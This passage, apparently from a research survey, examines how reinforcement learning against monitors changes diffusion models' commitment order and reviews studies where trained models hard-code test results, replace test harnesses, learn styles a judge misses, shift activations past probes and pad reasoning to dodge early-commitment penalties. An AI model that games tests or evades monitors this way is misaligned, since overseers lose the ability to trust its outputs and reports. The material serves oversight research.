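What a policy can learn to hide depends on its inputs. The policy of Jazbec and colleagues does not receive the words themselves, so it could delay an answer only if it could identify the answer from its position on the canvas or the model's confidence in it. For the same reason, the policy can be used with other models, and policies trained on LLaDA mostly worked about as well on Dream as policies trained on Dream. The ReMaRL policy also receives the predictor's hidden states, which can carry information about what a token means. Without them, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.1%.

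Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026) compared these inputs in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, keeping the rest of the policy the same. Hidden states alone worked poorly, but adding them to the confidences cut the number of passes on GSM8K from 52.9 to 42.1 at 98% of the accuracy of one-token-at-a-time decoding. Developers who only want speed therefore have a reason to give the policy hidden states, which could also help it recognise an answer, or a copied test result, and commit it late.

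Hong and colleagues argue that freezing the predictor reduces the risk of over-optimising the reward, and that the combined system largely inherits the original model's safety properties. This is reasonable for harmful knowledge or skills, because a policy that only picks positions cannot add them. It is less reassuring for a trajectory monitor, because the monitor reads the commitment order, which is the one thing this kind of training changes.

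### Training the predictor under a fixed rule

The order can also change when the commit rule stays the same. *d1* (2025) trained the predictor with reinforcement learning, while the sampler always committed the two tokens in the current block of 32 that the predictor was most confident about. Training changes those confidences. If it makes the predictor less confident in an answer without changing which answer ranks first, the sampler will commit the answer later, and the text can stay the same.

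Ordinary fine-tuning already moves the order in this way. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) scored how closely models followed reading order, with 1.0 for strictly left to right. After fine-tuning on long worked solutions, with no commitment order chosen by the experimenters, LLaDA-8B's score rose from 0.73 to 0.81, and that of Dream-7B, already near the limit, from 0.92 to 0.93. The paper suggests that step-by-step solutions reward a model for settling earlier tokens first.

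The type of diffusion training also seems to matter. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared Dream with SDAR, a model trained to denoise one block after another. Both started from autoregressive models, but SDAR followed reading order more closely on every version of the measure. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of LLaDA before and after fine-tuning, because Dream and SDAR can differ in many other ways.

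Some methods train the model's confidence in its tokens directly. *dParallel* (2025) found that LLaDA-style models become certain of their tokens one after another, from left to right, even though they predict all positions at once. It therefore uses certainty as a training signal, so that the model is certain enough to commit more tokens early. For a trajectory monitor that relies on entropy at commitment, the distribution of entropies would change after such training even if the model's reasoning had not.

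A developer can combine the two kinds of training. Hong and colleagues first trained LLaDA's predictor with the algorithm from *d1*, then trained an unmasking policy for it. GSM8K accuracy rose from 75.1% with the confidence rule to 76.4% with the trained policy. In the method of Raajesh and colleagues, the same weights produce the order and the tokens, so a penalty on the order would also affect the predictions. Keeping the order rule fixed as a safeguard prevents only the training of a separate policy.

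These experiments all used masked models, most often LLaDA. DiffusionGemma's entropy bound also depends on the network's probabilities, so training the network should shift its commitment order too. But its sampler can undo acceptances, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

### An illustration with two orders

The following numbers are invented to show how the terms of the objective interact. Suppose a model can write the same correct text in two orders, committing either the answer or the reasoning first. Before training, the answer-first order has a probability of 0.8. Both orders earn the same task reward, but the monitor's penalty, λm, is 0.5 for the answer-first order and zero for the reasoning-first order.

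The policy that maximises J gives each trace a probability proportional to π_ref(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β). The task reward is the same for both orders and cancels, which leaves

π*(answer first) = 0.8 · e^(−0.5/β) / (0.8 · e^(−0.5/β) + 0.2)

| β | Probability of the answer-first order | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

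With β at 0.1, the average penalty falls almost to zero, and users still receive the same text. If the early answer was a sign that the model had guessed and then written a justification, training has removed that sign, but the model may still be guessing.

Whether β limits the shift in order depends on what the divergence compares. Hong et al.'s theoretical objective compares the probabilities of finished texts. In the example, both orders produce the same text, so this divergence stays at zero however far the order shifts, and the best policy would drop the answer-first order completely at any β. The loss they use in practice estimates the divergence from the probabilities of whole traces, so it does limit the shift. Jazbec et al. and Shibaev et al. omit the divergence term, which is equivalent to setting β to zero.

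The result also depends on how common the benign-looking order was before training. If the reasoning-first order had a prior probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, the answer-first order would still have a probability of 0.87 at β = 0.1. In practice, training might never sample the rare order and so never reinforce it. Rarity would do little to prevent the change in existing models, at least on some tasks, since both orders were common in LLaDA-8B's MATH-500 responses on a 512-token canvas. But those responses answered different questions, and the model could still use the same order almost every time on any single question.

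### When the order affects the answer

The example assumes that the order has no effect on quality. Mohamud and colleagues point out that this holds for a perfect predictor. If the model commits two words a and b one at a time, the chain rule of probability gives

p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b)

so either order produces the same distribution of texts. Real predictors make errors, and some orders expose more of them. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about two houses, where Robert lives in the first house and Tom likes pizza. A model that starts with the name for the first house can read it directly from the clues. One that starts with the second house has to work out both who lives there and what that person eats.

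They also measured how much the order can matter on GSM8K. The sampler chose at random among the five most confident positions, and the model always took its most probable token, so only the order varied. With ten runs per question, at least one run was correct on more than 92% of the questions, clearly above the accuracy of a single run with the confidence rule. For many questions, then, the order alone determined whether the answer was right.

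Committing a token early can change the denoising path even if the token is correct. Sakurai and colleagues looked at positions where the model's current prediction already matched the final text, which some methods treat as safe to commit. For 28.7% of these positions, committing early would have produced a canvas that never appeared in the original run. The final answer may stay the same, but the predictor receives different inputs along the way.

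In the two-order example, let d be the task reward of the answer-first order minus that of the reasoning-first order. The ratio of their probabilities after training becomes

π*(answer first) / π*(reasoning first) = 4 · e^((d − 0.5)/β)

If d is larger than 0.5, the monitor's penalty is too small to reduce the answer-first order's share below its starting value. Sudoku experiments by Mohamud and colleagues provide realistic values. Their network solved 91.5% of puzzles when it first filled the cell with the widest gap between its two most probable digits, 18.7% when it first filled the cell with the highest single probability, and 7.3% when it filled cells in random order.

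Suppose the sampler uses the wide-gap order 80% of the time and the highest-probability order otherwise, and a monitor penalises the wide-gap order by 0.5. Then d is 0.73, and training would raise the wide-gap order's share to 91% at β = 0.25 and to 98% at β = 0.1. Only a penalty above 0.73 would reduce its share.

The task reward and the monitor can also favour the same order. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) trained LLaDA with reinforcement learning and reached 89.1% on GSM8K with a fixed left-to-right order, compared with 82.2% with a fixed random order. In the controlled experiment described earlier, delaying the answer also made LLaDA and Dream more accurate. So if a monitor penalises early answers and the model begins to reason first, the change could be a real improvement rather than a misleading trace.

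Staging harms performance least when the order has little effect on the result. A model that copies expected test results from its prompt has those results available at every step, so it probably loses nothing by committing them last. A model that has to work out a hard answer loses more if the order that the monitor scores well disrupts the work. A penalty on the order may therefore interfere with legitimate work on difficult problems and barely reduce copying.

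### How the penalty enters the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward can make training favour the wrong outputs even when no one is trying to hide anything. Jazbec and colleagues first rewarded speed by subtracting a penalty for the number of steps from the correctness score. The policy soon committed all the tokens at once and was often wrong. Early in training, every answer in a group could be incorrect, and the fastest still scored above the group's average, so GRPO reinforced it.

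The reward R_task − λm has the same structure. When all the answers to a prompt fail, or all succeed, the task reward doesn't distinguish them, so the answer whose trace has the lowest monitor score m gets the highest reward. The update then trains the model only to produce traces with lower m.

A smaller λ does not always weaken the penalty's effect. Some versions of GRPO, including the one that Shibaev and colleagues use, divide each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a group has four correct answers and two of them get a penalty of 0.5, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which become −1, −1, 1 and 1 after the division. A penalty of 0.05 gives the same result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula, because λ cancels out in groups like this one.

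Shibaev and colleagues discard every group in which all eight answers get the same reward, because it contains nothing to learn from. If the reward also included a monitor's score, many of these groups would have unequal rewards and stay in training.

Jazbec and colleagues solved their problem by multiplying. For a run that takes n of at most T steps, their reward is

R = r · (1 − n/T)^α

where r is the score for correctness and α sets the value of speed. A wrong answer with r = 0 now earns nothing, however fast it is. A developer could treat a monitor the same way, with a reward of R_task · (1 − m), and wrong answers with innocent traces would earn nothing either. Among correct answers, the incentive would remain. If R_task is 1 and m is 0.5 for the answer-first order, that order earns 0.5 and the other earns 1, just as in the two-order example.

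Adding a monitor also removes a theoretical guarantee. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training the order for correctness brings the distribution of outputs closer to that of the training data. The proof requires a reward that depends only on the finished text and takes its maximum value for every answer in the training data. A penalty on the trace breaks the first condition, because two identical texts can receive different rewards.

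### Indirect pressure

Training can change the commitment order even if the reward doesn't include the monitor's score. The most common example is a reward for speed. With α set to 10, one policy of Jazbec and colleagues generated most of the text in few steps and used most of its steps on the last block, where it wrote the numerical answer. This improved accuracy at high speed, but the steps would be distributed differently from those used to calibrate a monitor on the original sampler.

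Using fewer steps also leaves less order to read, because more tokens are committed in the same step. If a sampler fills 256 positions evenly in 128 steps, only 0.4% of token pairs commit in the same step. With eight steps, the share is at least 12%, and if each step commits twice as many tokens as the one before, it is about a third. *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined training with a sampler that used seven or eight steps where the usual setting takes up to 128. On planning tasks, this combination scored higher than an earlier training method that used the full number of steps.

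Developers can also select or rearrange the traces on which a model trains. Myrzakhan and Shen (2026), in *Learning When to Commit*, start from a correct response and change only the order in which its tokens appear. At each round they look for the token that would make the rest easiest to predict. If h_j is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position j, the value of revealing position i is

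g_i = Σ(j ≠ i) [h_j(before) − h_j(after revealing i)]

The sum covers the other open positions. The method first reveals the token with the highest value, provided that value is positive and the token is already plausible under the model. Revealing an uncertain token made about five times as many other positions predictable as revealing a confident one. In one example, revealing the number "12" first completes the response in three rounds instead of six.

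Myrzakhan and Shen then train the predictor on the intermediate canvases of these rearranged runs, using 52,000 correct traces for LLaDA. The trained model generated GSM8K answers up to ten times as fast as a baseline. The training also makes the model more confident in tokens it already predicts correctly. Because this added confidence carries over to failed runs, Myrzakhan and Shen penalize divergence from the original model's predictions on failed traces.

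A developer could use the same procedure to produce staged traces by choosing, among the possible orders for a correct response, the one that a monitor rates least suspicious, and training on it. It is uncertain how well this would work, because the speedup alone does not show how closely the trained model reproduces the order it was trained on.

Filtering can produce a similar result, but more slowly. Sakurai and colleagues train their policy only on traces that end in a correct answer. A developer might add a second filter that drops traces flagged by a monitor. Suppose this filter removes half of the answer-first traces in each round, and the model then reproduces the remaining mixture exactly. Starting from 0.8, the share of answer-first traces falls to 0.67 after one round, 0.33 after three and 0.03 after seven. The last two values are close to those in the two-order example with β at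 0.25 and 0.1.

Choosing between finished models by monitor score can also affect the commitment order users get, without changing any weights. Jazbec and colleagues trained each policy with two random seeds and kept the one with the lower final loss, which is ordinary practice. A developer could instead keep the checkpoint with the lowest monitor score. The choice can matter because similar training settings sometimes produce quite different orders. When Jazbec and colleagues raised α from 4 to 10 in small steps, each policy ended up close to one of two types, one moderate and one very fast, rather than speeding up gradually.

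Selecting a checkpoint once applies fairly weak pressure. If the scores of ten checkpoints follow a normal distribution, the lowest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the developer can choose only among orders that training has already produced. The pressure grows if each new round of training starts from the checkpoint selected in the previous one.

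## What happened when autoregressive models were trained against monitors

The concern that training against a monitor could make a denoising trace misleading comes from experiments with autoregressive models. In 2025, researchers found that a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought can learn to hide its reward hacking. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and several other later papers cite this result. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) examined which monitors fail during training and why.

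### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. They switched off the model's chain of thought, so the monitors had only its answers and its activations, or hidden states. Each of the three tasks had a loophole:

- In coding, the model earned 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could replace the function that ran the tests with its own, so a wrong solution could also earn 3.5.
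- In medical chat, it earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested.
- In short biographies, the reward combined the number of facts, the share of them that were true, and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counted double, so the model could gain by inventing some.

Most of the experiments used the coding task. A run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the model's answers became useless. All ten runs without a monitor counted as hacking.

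One monitor was a probe, trained on other datasets to recognise deception, that read the activations in layer 22 of 36. On coding answers from outside the training set, it caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other answers. The other monitor was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which read the problem and the answer and scored the answer from 0 to 10. It caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the other answers. The judge's instructions described reward hacking in general terms, without naming the loophole, and included a warning not to trust explanations in the answer.

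Every flagged answer lost 3 points, so the reward was the penalised reward from the previous section, R_task − λm, with λ = 3 and m = 1 for flagged answers and 0 for others. Most runs still ended in hacking with either monitor. The model solved slightly more problems after training against the judge than it did before training, and slightly fewer after training against the probe. It solved far more when trained on the same task without the loophole.

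### How the model evaded the probe

A probe's score can fall because the model writes a different kind of answer, one that the probe already misjudged before training. It can also fall because the model represents the same answer differently. To separate these, Wong and colleagues passed each answer y through both the trained model and the original model:

drift(y) = s(h_θ(y)) − s(h_0(y))

Here h_θ(y) and h_0(y) are the activations of the trained and the original model, and s is the probe's score, from 0 to 1. A negative drift means that the probe scores the same text as more innocent after training.

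In all runs with a probe penalty, the model first moved to hacks that the probe already missed. The drift came later, once hacking was the dominant behaviour, and averaged −0.24 (95% interval −0.37 to −0.12). Testing only the finished model would reveal both effects but not their order. The drift was largest in the layer that the probe read, smaller in layer 18, and absent in layer 9.

It is surprising that a penalty in the reward caused any drift, because GRPO uses only the reward and never calculates how a change in the activations would lower the probe's score. Wong and colleagues say their result contradicts earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which models shifted their representations when the probe's score was part of the loss function, so that training optimised against it directly.

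The studies may disagree because their probes read different networks. Many earlier studies ran their probes on a frozen copy of the model, whereas Wong and colleagues probed the activations of the model being trained. With a frozen copy, a shift in the trained model's activations cannot change the probe's score, so the reward cannot reinforce that shift. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Drift also occurred without hacking. Wong and colleagues trained a second probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those three runs with this probe in the reward, the model neither hacked nor drifted. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32.

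In one run with a more sensitive version of the general probe, the probe wrongly flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The model never took up hacking, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. Wong and colleagues found that the probe caught 89% of a collection of known hacks before the run but only 48% afterwards. The training record showed a well-behaved model and far fewer false alarms, even though the probe had become much worse at catching hacks.

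### How the model evaded the judge

To find out what fooled the judge, Wong and colleagues had language models list features of the answers, then checked which features were associated with the judge's mistakes. The table shows how common four of these features were among hacks.

| Feature of the hack | Without a monitor | With the judge | Judge's accuracy when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | Lower |
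| Test output with labels | 5% | 21% | Lower |
| Remark that the code is broken or inefficient | 42% | 6% | Higher |
| Prose before the code | 20% | 37% | Higher |

The model added justifications and dropped admissions. The admissions may have mattered more, because their correlation with the judge's accuracy was 0.17, compared with only about −0.03 for explanations and labels. The changes may not all be evasion, since opening prose (last row) became more common even though it correlated with higher judge accuracy.

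Training also lowered the accuracy of judges that the model had not been trained against. In the first three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A second judge would therefore have been a poor check on the first.

A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would withstand having a model trained against it. GLM 5.1, a more capable model than Qwen3 235B, started with almost the same accuracy, about 85%. But Qwen3-4B solved 19.4% of the test problems after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B.

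### Patterned and random errors

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by flipping a share of the true labels at random. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving performance.

The reason is that a random error has nothing to do with how the model writes the hack. Let q(z) be the probability that a monitor flags a hack written in style z. In the coding task, the expected reward for that hack is

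3.5 − 3 · q(z)

If the errors are random, q is the same for every style, and rewriting a hack in a different style doesn't increase its reward. If the errors follow a pattern, some styles get more reward than others, and training makes the higher-reward styles more common.

Suppose a judge flags 95% of hacks in a common style A and 10% of hacks in a rare style B, which makes up one hack in twenty. It catches 91% of hacks overall. A hack in style A earns a reward of 0.65 on average, and one in style B earns 3.2. If the judge still caught 91% of hacks but made its errors at random, hacks in either style would earn about 0.8. Once training has made B the usual style, the original judge catches only about 10% of hacks. These numbers are invented, but Wong and colleagues saw the same kind of decline in real judges.

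Flipping some of the real judge's verdicts at random would not fix this. If a developer flipped 10% of them, the judge would still flag only 18% of hacks in style B. The artificial monitors worked because they started from the true labels, which a developer with a hidden loophole doesn't have.

Random errors do not make a weak monitor strong enough. Wong and colleagues estimate that with 90% accuracy a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, because the model solves around 35% of problems. By the same arithmetic, with 70% accuracy a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. For a solve rate p and accuracy a, honesty pays better when

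0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a) > 3.5 − 3a, which simplifies to a > 1 − p/2

At a solve rate of 20%, the monitor has to be right more than 90% of the time, while at a solve rate of 49%, being right about 76% of the time is enough. This calculation treats every hack as successful and ignores how GRPO rescales rewards, but it shows why problem difficulty matters.

### Penalty strength, screening and easier problems

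Wong and colleagues measured the monitor's contribution to the reward by dividing the size of the penalty by the size of the other rewards, averaged over the first 20 training steps. When this ratio was higher, fewer runs hacked (correlation −0.65), but there was more drift away from the probe (correlation −0.24). Penalties with half the usual weight did not reduce hacking. The previous section's example, where λ cancelled out, is therefore a special case in which the answers in a group differ only in whether the monitor penalises them.

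The strongest setting doubled the penalty's weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. In 40% of these runs, the model ended up producing only wrong answers. Many were trivial programs that didn't attempt the problem, and the probe gave them low scores. Jazbec and colleagues' policy failed in a similar way when they subtracted a penalty for slowness and it learned to produce wrong answers quickly.

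Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the policy update instead of penalising them. Screening with the probe removed the drift completely, because an answer could not get more reward from a slightly lower probe score. The model still hacked in ways the probe missed from the start. Screening with the judge did not help.

Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every successful hack, but even this perfect screening failed in four of ten runs. It left in answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. Training on those answers reinforced the habit of replacing the tests, which the model then used on problems it had no solution for. A filter on denoising traces, like the one in the previous section, could leave a similar gap if it removes only traces that meet a narrow definition.

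Easier problems helped with and without a monitor. In unmonitored runs, using problems that the model could already solve 49% of the time, rather than 20%, cut the share of runs that hacked from 100% to 60% and delayed hacking by about 70 steps on average. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems barely changed the result, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

### The medical and biography tasks

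Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used screening with the probes and a more capable judge. The table gives the percentage-point change in the hacking rate compared with training without a monitor.

| Task | Monitor | Before the improvements | After the improvements |
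|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

In both medical results, the hacking rate matches that of a model trained without the loophole. The improved judge did not lower medical accuracy, and the improved probe lowered it by 1.2 points. In the biographies, unmonitored training had cut the share of true facts from 0.23 to 0.11. Training with the improved judge raised it to 0.32, still below the 0.49 reached by training without the loophole.

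The biography probe did badly because the hacks changed. It caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during reinforcement learning.

The successes depended on information that a developer may lack. Wong and colleagues set the sensitivity of several monitors using examples of the hack they wanted to prevent. The improved medical probe also flagged 48% of honest answers in a held-out test, so screening with it discards much good training data. Still, putting a monitor in the reward doesn't always lead to evasion. On two tasks it reduced the unwanted behaviour itself, as measured by checks that did not use the monitor's score.

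### Less informative reasoning without a monitor in the reward

Reasoning can become less informative even when training involves no monitor. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) collected the reasoning of the model gpt-oss-20b on 15,000 mathematics problems it had solved. They had another model rewrite this reasoning in the voice of a character, such as a patient Sherlock Holmes. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the rewritten examples, none of which involved hiding anything.

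To test the result, the original and fine-tuned models were each given a second task to complete secretly alongside the main one, such as saving a particular text to a file. A monitor read only the reasoning. Its score was the share of completed secret tasks that it flagged, multiplied by the share of ordinary runs that it did not flag. The monitor scored 0.94 on the original model and 0.68 on the fine-tuned one. When the models were instructed to hide the secret task, the score fell to 0.22 on the fine-tuned model and changed little on the original.

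The fine-tuned model also wrote shorter reasoning, but it remained harder to monitor when Yong and colleagues compared reasoning of equal length. The drop in monitorability was smaller when the secret task was hard enough to require written reasoning (0.07) than when the model could do the task without it (0.16). In agent experiments with a larger model, longer runs were easier to monitor. Asking the fine-tuned model to openly report hidden goals recovered much of the loss, so training had changed what the model disclosed by default more than what it could disclose.

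A flawed reward can have a similar effect. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded models for outputs that contradicted the instructions, such as exceeding a word limit, regardless of their reasoning. The models learned to write up to three times the permitted length while still reasoning about how to stay within the limit. Across three tasks and three models, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks.

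A penalty for moving away from the original model may contribute to such a mismatch. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs that both learned to hack, and the model's reasoning failed to match its actions only in the run with a KL penalty. Two runs are very little evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that the β term in the previous section keeps a trace faithful to what the model does.

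Weak pressure may do little harm. OpenAI accidentally let graders read the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of monitorability. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs' outputs. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees but points out that the tests could have missed a narrow effect. If a model had occasionally mentioned a harmful goal and the grader had penalized only those mentions, the model could have stopped mentioning the goal while its general monitorability score stayed the same.

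Training can also use a monitor's verdict to reward openness. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe in their reasoning how a hint or an instruction in the prompt had affected them, in one version with rewards from language-model judges. Monitorability generally improved. The gains are hard to measure exactly because a model that gives the answer a hint suggests might have given it without the hint, so they calculated upper and lower bounds on how often the monitor detects answers that the hint caused. For one model and one type of hint, a form of training without the judges' rewards raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points and lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.22.

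### Which conditions carry over to denoising traces

Several of the diffusion studies in the previous section also used GRPO, so the training algorithm carries over to diffusion models. Monitors of diffusion models should also make patterned errors. For the trajectory monitor in the earlier coding example, the style z includes the commitment order, and q(z) is low for hacks that commit the copied values last. Qwen3-4B began with hacks that the probe already missed, and a diffusion model could do the same if its untrained sampler sometimes commits the copied values late.

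Evading a monitor is likely to have different side effects in a diffusion model. Qwen3-4B had to change its answers or its activations to evade a monitor, and the explanations it added were visible in its output. A diffusion model that changes only its commitment order leaves no such sign in the finished text.

The protection that Yong and colleagues found for hard tasks may be weaker in a diffusion model. When an autoregressive model needs to write out its reasoning, that reasoning stays in the text, but a diffusion model can use a draft and then overwrite it. A monitor then has access to the draft only if the log includes it.

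None of the rates carry over to diffusion models. Wong and colleagues trained one model with 4 billion parameters, on loopholes they had built themselves, and an autoregressive model has no commitment order to train. Drift also depends on which part of a diffusion system the developer trains. If the developer freezes the predictor and trains only a separate unmasking policy, the predictor's activations for a given canvas cannot change, so drift cannot affect a probe that reads them. The policy could still steer the run through canvases that the probe misclassifies.

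## What happened when early commitment itself was penalised

The trajectory monitor in the earlier coding example judges how early the model commits the copied test results. The closest published experiment on training against such a monitor used an autoregressive model. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalised Llama-3.1-8B for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning. All six runs with this penalty ended with a median early-commitment score of zero, but in three of them the model was cheating on about nine tasks in ten.

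### Audits based on when an answer settles

An autoregressive model writes its answer after its reasoning, so the order of its tokens cannot show when it settled on the answer. An auditor can instead cut the reasoning short and force an answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi et al., 2025) introduces TRACE, which does this at several points in the reasoning and measures how much reward the forced answers earn. A model that exploits a loophole can earn the reward after very little reasoning, which lets TRACE find reward hacking that the model's reasoning does not mention.

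One of the loopholes used to test TRACE gave full reward to any negative number. The model kept its reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the result, so a language model reading the reasoning often missed the hack. TRACE caught it because the answers the model was forced to give early were negative too.

TRACE needs access to the reward. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by measuring how early the forced answers agree with the model's final answer. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 50 GSM8K problems, once without a hint and once with the correct answer as a hint. With the hint, at least four of five forced answers matched the final answer after a median of 3% of the reasoning, compared with 73% without it. This measure separated hinted from unhinted runs with an AUROC of 0.878, which rose to 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model solved both with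 and without the hint.

Shen and colleagues had also expected agreement to fall back sometimes during honest reasoning, but a measure of such reversals did no better than chance. They treat early commitment as a reason to inspect a run more closely, not as proof of hacking, partly because it also occurs on easy problems without a hint.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, made the audit about 15 times faster than TRACE by replacing the sampled answers with the entropy of the model's prediction for the first answer token. All the methods they compared found shortcuts less reliably in code than in mathematics. They used the audit's results to attach warnings to suspect responses before a reward model scored them, but they did not train a language model on those scores.

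### Turning the audit into a penalty

Zhou and Tao adapted the measure of Shen and colleagues and put it into the reward. Each output consists of a stretch of reasoning and a final program a. The method cuts the reasoning after a fraction f_j of its length, appends a cue that opens a code block, and samples N = 4 programs of up to 64 tokens. Agreement at that cut is

c_j = (1/N) · Σ(n = 1 … N) Eq(a_{j,n}, a)

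where Eq is 1 if the sampled program a_{j,n} is identical to the final one apart from white space, and 0 otherwise. The score is a weighted sum over five cuts:

ψ = Σ_j w_j · c_j, with Σ_j w_j = 1

The weights follow the trapezoidal rule, which makes ψ the average height of the agreement curve between the first and last cut. Suppose that no sampled program matches at the first two cuts, half match in the middle, and all match after that:

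| Cut f_j | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w_j | 0.094 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| Agreement c_j | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Then ψ = 0.5 · 0.3125 + 0.25 + 0.094 = 0.5. A model that has its answer from the first cut scores 1, and one that settles on it only by the last cut scores 0.09.

GRPO generates eight outputs per prompt, and the penalty compares each output's ψ with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

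z_i = (ψ_i − μ) / σ

R_i = R_env,i − α · max(z_i, 0)

R_env is the reward from the coding task, and α was 1. If all eight scores are equal, z is zero. Otherwise, only outputs that committed earlier than their group's average lose reward. If seven outputs score 0 and one scores 0.5, the last has a z of about 2.6. Its z would be the same if it scored 0.05, because dividing by σ removes the scale.

In a variant that needed less compute, the score was the agreement at a single cut, 25% of the way through the reasoning. The output in the table would score 0 under this variant, although its ψ is 0.5.

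### Equal scores, different behaviour

The tasks were short Python problems from a set called MBPP, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. Only the visible test counted towards the reward, so the model could hard-code the answer to that test. For example, if a function should find the largest of three numbers and the visible test checks that (2, 9, 4) gives 9, a function that always returns 9 passes. Outputs also lost reward unless they contained at least 200 characters and 40 words of reasoning before the code.

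Before training, Zhou and Tao tested their monitors on 256 outputs from a run without a monitor, half of them hacks. The AUROC was 0.751 for ψ, 0.732 for the single cut, and 0.775 for a probe on the model's activations. A language-model judge reached only 0.505, so they left it out of the training experiments. They then did three training runs of 120 steps with each remaining monitor and examined 128 outputs from the end of each run.

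In the table, a hack is a program that passes the visible test but fails a hidden one. The takeover step is the first of five consecutive steps at which fewer than 10% of outputs passed the hidden tests. The last column gives the single-cut score for the single-cut runs and ψ for all others.

| Monitor in training | Seed | Takeover step | Hacks | Passed all tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
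| None | – | 54 | 98% | 0% | 1 |
| Probe | 0 | 28 | 95% | 1% | 1 |
| Probe | 1 | 58 | 97% | 1% | 1 |
| Probe | 2 | 49 | 96% | 1% | 1 |
| Five cuts (ψ) | 0 | never | 16% | 42% | 0 |
| Five cuts (ψ) | 1 | 40 | 94% | 1% | 0 |
| Five cuts (ψ) | 2 | 96 | 88% | 3% | 0 |
| Single cut | 0 | 54 | 93% | 1% | 0 |
| Single cut | 1 | never | 13% | 30% | 0 |
| Single cut | 2 | never | 9% | 34% | 0 |

Runs with the same penalty but different random seeds ended at opposite extremes, and the median score was zero in both cases. The mean scores were no more useful. With five cuts, the means were between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. With a single cut, the run full of hacks had a mean of 0.020, while the two better runs had means of 0.127 and 0.154. A developer who chose the single-cut run with the lowest mean score would have ended up with the one that had the most hacks.

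The penalty may still have reduced hacking in some runs. The probe had almost no effect on training, for a reason explained below, so four runs were in practice unmonitored. All four ended in hacking, compared with three of the six runs with a commitment penalty. This difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.2). The other three penalised runs might also have started hacking with more training, since one of the five-cut runs did not start until step 96 of 120.

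In the three better runs, 42% to 56% of programs failed the visible test. Zhou and Tao read 90 of these failures and judged 88 to be real attempts with mistakes. Among the programs that passed the visible test, 70% to 79% also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3% in the runs where hacking took over.

### How the model delayed its commitment

In the runs where hacking took over, the reasoning began with stock phrases. In one five-cut run, all 128 outputs opened with a promise to read the test cases carefully, and 119 of the 120 hacks were hard-coded results. In the other five-cut run, 123 outputs opened with a generic multi-step plan. In the single-cut run, every output started by describing the function definition. Zhou and Tao conclude that the model used planning text and filler to delay committing until after the measurement, then wrote the hack.

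Filler alone does not lower the score. Two of the probe runs also opened with stock phrases, and their median ψ was 1. The visible test is in the prompt throughout, so a model could hard-code the test's expected result at any cut. A score of zero therefore implies that the model, when interrupted, did not write the program it would have written at the end.

With five cuts, ψ can be zero only if agreement is zero at every cut, including the one at 90%, because all five weights are positive. In at least half of the outputs, none of the 20 sampled programs matched the final one even when the model was given 90% of its reasoning, so the change was more than a late start.

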